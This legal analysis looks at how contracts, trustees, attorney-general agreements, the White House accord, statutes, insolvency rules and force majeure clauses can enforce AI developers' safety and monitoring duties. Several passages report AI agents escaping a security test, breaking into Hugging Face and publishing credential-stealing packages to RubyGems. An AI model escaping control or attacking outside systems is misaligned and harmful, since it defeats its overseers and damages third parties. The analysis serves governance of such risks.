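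So if a regulator made every AI developer sign a form that repeated the developer's statutory duties, the hospital probably couldn't sue on the form. But the parties negotiated the model contract and no statute dictates its terms, so the hospital would have to argue about what they intended. Its best evidence might be a statement that monitoring protects the public, which the supplier may have included to help it get a court order.

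In English law, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. An outsider can also enforce a term that purports to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend them to enforce it. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, and "anyone whose computers an Agent damages" would probably be enough. Many English contracts exclude the Act to prevent such claims.

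### Naming an enforcer

A developer won't let every possible victim sue, but it might accept one enforcer, as companies that issue bonds do. They owe duties to thousands of scattered bondholders, so a trustee acts for all of them, and individual holders usually can't sue unless the trustee fails to.

The evaluator suits promise 5, since it will know at once if the developer has locked it out. It suits the other promises less well, because it may depend on the developer for future work. A regulator has investigators and a public mandate, but a private contract can't give it legal powers or oblige it to act. A professional trustee with its own technical adviser is probably the best choice for the rest:

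> The Safety Trustee may enforce promises 1 to 5 in its own name by seeking a court order, but may not claim damages. Nobody else outside this agreement may enforce it. The parties will not amend or waive promises 1 to 5 without the Trustee's written consent. The Developer will keep $5 million on deposit to pay for the Trustee's technical and legal advice.

Under the third sentence, the supplier can't sell its consent to a breach unless the trustee agrees. The trustee also needs funding, because it can't credibly threaten to enforce the duty if it can't afford a lawyer.

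An English court can give the trustee any remedy that a party could get. An American federal judge might ask what harm the trustee itself had suffered. State judges are often less strict about this, so an American contract should send these disputes to a state court.

### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

Charities have the same difficulty, since their beneficiaries are often too many or too vaguely defined to sue. In American states, the attorney general protects the beneficiaries' interests instead. In October 2025 OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the change. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General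 Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that its directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI also promised Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

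Unlike the supplier in the model contract, an attorney general would not lose rent by suing. But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and it describes many of its terms as "Representations" that the attorney general "understands" OpenAI will implement. OpenAI could argue that breaking one of these would only free the state to challenge the restructuring again. The state could reply that the terms follow the words "It is therefore agreed", and that the parties would be unlikely to have chosen a court for disputes about nonbinding promises.

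The nonprofit is a second possible enforcer, because the memorandum requires a contract giving its safety committee an effective right to approve the company's safety decisions. The committee seems to use its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring. However, the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critical source, finds that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. The second, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline. The other nine would have to decide whether to enforce a contract against a company they also direct.

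California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after about 700 of the company's agents escaped from a security test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two statutes, on unfair competition and public nuisance. To win under them, the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI promised it anything about test environments. It can use OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring as evidence that the company misled people, and can seek penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law. The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

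California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told the AP that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

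### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Each company agreed to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check them, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

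CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January.

Nobody can sue a company for missing these dates. But a company that falsely announces that it has hired an auditor may have deceived its customers, which is a matter for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to Baker Botts, the FTC is already investigating leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A company that hires a lenient auditor hasn't lied, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't specify a testing method. A supplier could turn the commitment into a contractual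 duty by copying it into the compute contract and adding what the auditor must test.

| Promise | Who can enforce it | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Model contract as first drafted | The supplier or the developer | Damages, court orders, self-help |
| Model contract with a trustee | The trustee too | Court orders at the trustee's request |
| OpenAI's memorandum with California | The attorney general, and the nonprofit through its contract with the company | Uncertain, perhaps a court order or a new challenge to the restructuring |
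| White House accord | Nobody | Bad publicity, or a deception case if a company lies about complying |

### What statutes add

Statutes bind developers whether or not a customer or supplier bargained for safety. As of December 2026, the main ones for developers of the most capable models are as follows.

| Law | Main safety duty | Deadline for reporting incidents | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Status |
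|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Attorney general, $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar | 72 hours | Attorney general, $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce serious risks | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | European Commission, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

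Illinois also requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring, and California laws signed in autumn 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors. The supplier in the model contract could get better evidence from a statutory audit than it could gather itself, if the contract entitles it to a copy.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) explains that a developer that loses control of a model has to tell California only if somebody dies or is injured. If an agent escapes and attacks another company, the developer will often have no duty to report it. The tighter version of promise 2 would cover such an attack, because it counts any connection to an unauthorised computer as an incident.

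The EU definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

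California penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks, which also gives them a reason to promise less. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI published a new framework in May 2026 to comply with the Californian and EU rules. Its older Preparedness Framework covers models used only inside the company and commits OpenAI to working with outside testers. The new one largely covers released models and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. A supplier that wants the older commitments would have to attach them to its contract.

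Sometimes a statute requires the contract itself. Under Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act, a company that supplies components or services for a high-risk AI system, such as a tool that screens job applicants, must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A developer whose model runs inside the screening tool would have to sign such an agreement, and a compute supplier might too, since the article also covers "services". The EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026, so this duty will start on 2 December 2027 for most systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. National authorities will enforce it.

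EU customers are already passing requirements on to their suppliers by contract. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) gives examples that African suppliers face, such as audit clauses and incident-notification requirements. A lender in Paris could require a credit-scoring company in Nairobi to report incidents within 72 hours, and could sue if it didn't. The clause would not by itself make the company subject to the Act.

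### When the developer is sold

A safety duty can remain in force after a sale but have no practical effect. If the buyer acquires the developer's shares, the developer still owes promises 1 to 5, but its new owner may want to cut the safety team to save money. If the buyer acquires only the models and the agent business, it owes the supplier nothing unless it agrees to. The developer would still be bound by promise 1 but would have no agents left to monitor.

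Many compute contracts require the supplier's consent to a change of control. According to Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026), a change of control without that consent may let the supplier terminate, raise prices or demand the remaining committed payments at once. Eight months into the model contract, those payments would total 2.8 billion dollars.

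A supplier could use this power to demand better monitoring as the price of its consent. But Mayer Brown advises buyers to bar the company they are buying from accepting conditions that would add operational obligations after the sale, unless the buyer approves. The supplier would in effect be negotiating with the buyer, perhaps days before the sale closes. If the contract says that the supplier may not unreasonably withhold consent, a court might also reject a demand for more safety work than the developer had promised. It would be better to settle the conditions when the parties first sign:

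> The Developer will not sell a model trained on the Cluster, or allow a change of control, unless the buyer has first agreed in writing with the Supplier to perform promises 1 to 5, or to ensure that the Developer performs them, until this agreement ends.

The clause makes the buyer a promisor, but the supplier has to act before the sale closes, because a buyer that has signed nothing is in much the same position as the second owner of a resold chip. A right to terminate on a change of control is easier to use, as OpenAI found after SpaceX bought Cursor, but using it ends the safety duties along with the rest of the contract.

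OpenAI's memorandum with California relies mainly on notice. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general 21 days before it consents to a change of control. Several of the nonprofit's powers over the company last only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board can give up those shares.

### When the developer is insolvent

In an American bankruptcy, the developer can choose which of its unfinished contracts to keep, subject to the court's approval. If it rejects the model contract, the rejection counts as a breach and gives the supplier an unsecured claim for damages. If the developer already owed $24 million in agreed sums for six months without monitoring, and unsecured creditors received ten cents on the dollar, the supplier would collect $2.4 million. Money held in escrow or a bond from a bank would protect the supplier much better.

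In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that rejecting a contract in bankruptcy doesn't cancel rights the other side has already received, so a company licensed to use a bankrupt firm's trademark could keep using it. The ruling might help a customer with a licence to a developer's model, but it doesn't help a supplier that is owed monitoring the developer has yet to do.

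A bankrupt developer has to keep or reject a contract as a whole, so it can't keep cheap chips and drop promise 1. Companies should therefore put safety duties in the compute contract, because the developer could reject a separate safety agreement without losing anything it needs.

Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a company, also weakens a supplier's ability to act without a court. The developer can usually wait until the court approves a reorganisation plan, which may take many months, before choosing whether to keep the contract. In the meantime, an automatic stay prevents the supplier from terminating without the judge's permission, and courts generally won't enforce a clause that ends the contract because of the bankruptcy. Even cutting the agents off from outside networks might violate the stay, so a supplier that discovers unwatched agents should go to the judge quickly.

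During the stay, the developer can still transfer the compute contract to a buyer that gives adequate assurance that it will perform, despite most clauses forbidding the transfer. The supplier could argue that adequate assurance of promise 3 requires the buyer to show that it has 20 safety engineers. But the developer could also sell a model without the contract, which would leave the safety promises with a company that is closing down.

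England has a similar limit on termination. Since 2020, a company that supplies goods or services to an insolvent customer generally can't end the contract because of the insolvency. It also loses any unused right to terminate for an earlier breach. A supplier that had tolerated the missing night shift for months would lose its right to terminate for that breach when the developer went into administration, an English rescue procedure. It could still terminate for a new breach, or ask a court for permission to terminate if continuing would cause it hardship.

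Public duties survive insolvency better than contractual ones. An American company in bankruptcy must still obey state law, and the automatic stay, which halts most legal action against the company, doesn't prevent a government from seeking an order to protect public safety. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a bankrupt company's trustee could not abandon a site containing oil contaminated with toxic chemicals in breach of state laws protecting public health. A state might argue that a bankrupt developer likewise can't leave a dangerous model unguarded, though no court appears to have considered this.

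### When a government order gets in the way

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. According to Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), the company was reportedly responding to a US export-control directive that restricted the models to US nationals, even among Anthropic's staff.

The law firm Bristows reports that AI vendors' standard terms often treat a government order as force majeure, an event outside a party's control that excuses it from performing. The customer usually has to keep paying. A customer in Ohio with only American staff might have argued that the directive did not stop Anthropic from serving it. Anthropic would probably have answered that it couldn't check every user's nationality overnight. The outcome would depend on whether the clause covers events that hinder performance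 or only those that prevent it.

The parties can write better terms for orders like this. Bristows suggests that customers ask for notice, a duty to try to overcome the disruption, prompt resumption, and a fee reduction or a right to end the contract. Those terms suit an interruption in supply, which leaves the customer without the service. A safety duty needs different terms because if monitoring stops, the agents can keep running and put people outside the contract at risk.

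Suppose eight of the developer's 20 safety engineers are not US nationals, and an order like the one in June bars them from its newest model. Under an ordinary force majeure clause, the developer could say that the order excuses its shortfall under promise 3, then keep selling agents to Americans with 12 engineers watching them. The order would have removed part of the safety team and left the danger where it was. The contract should excuse the safety duty only if the dangerous activity stops too:

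> An event outside the Developer's control excuses a failure to perform promises 1 to 3 only while no Agent affected by the failure is running. If a government order prevents the Developer from performing promises 1 to 5, the Developer will tell the Supplier within 24 hours, unless the order forbids this, and will promptly ask the authority for permission to perform.

The developer could fairly object that stopping its agents might cost it 4 million dollars a day for something that wasn't its fault. But the developer can prepare for the event more easily than outsiders can, for example by training substitutes or keeping a monitoring firm on standby. A grace period of a few hours and an exemption for services that hospitals depend on would answer much of the objection.

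An order may also make the safety work illegal, for instance by barring a British evaluator from the model. No court would then order the developer to give the evaluator access under promise 5. Promise 4 could still bind the developer, because waiting for a report is legal, but the wait might last for months unless the evaluator has a replacement. The developer may not have to accept a replacement that the contract doesn't mention. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), US sanctions obstructed payment in dollars, and the customer offered euros. The UK Supreme Court held that the shipowner could refuse the euros and rely on its force majeure clause, because the contract required dollars. The parties should therefore name an American evaluator in the contract as well as a British one.

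A government might also order a developer to run its agents without the promised safeguards. If the Department of War had carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, a supplier could not have used a private contract to block the order. The supplier could only have negotiated beforehand for the right to leave without penalty if such an order came.
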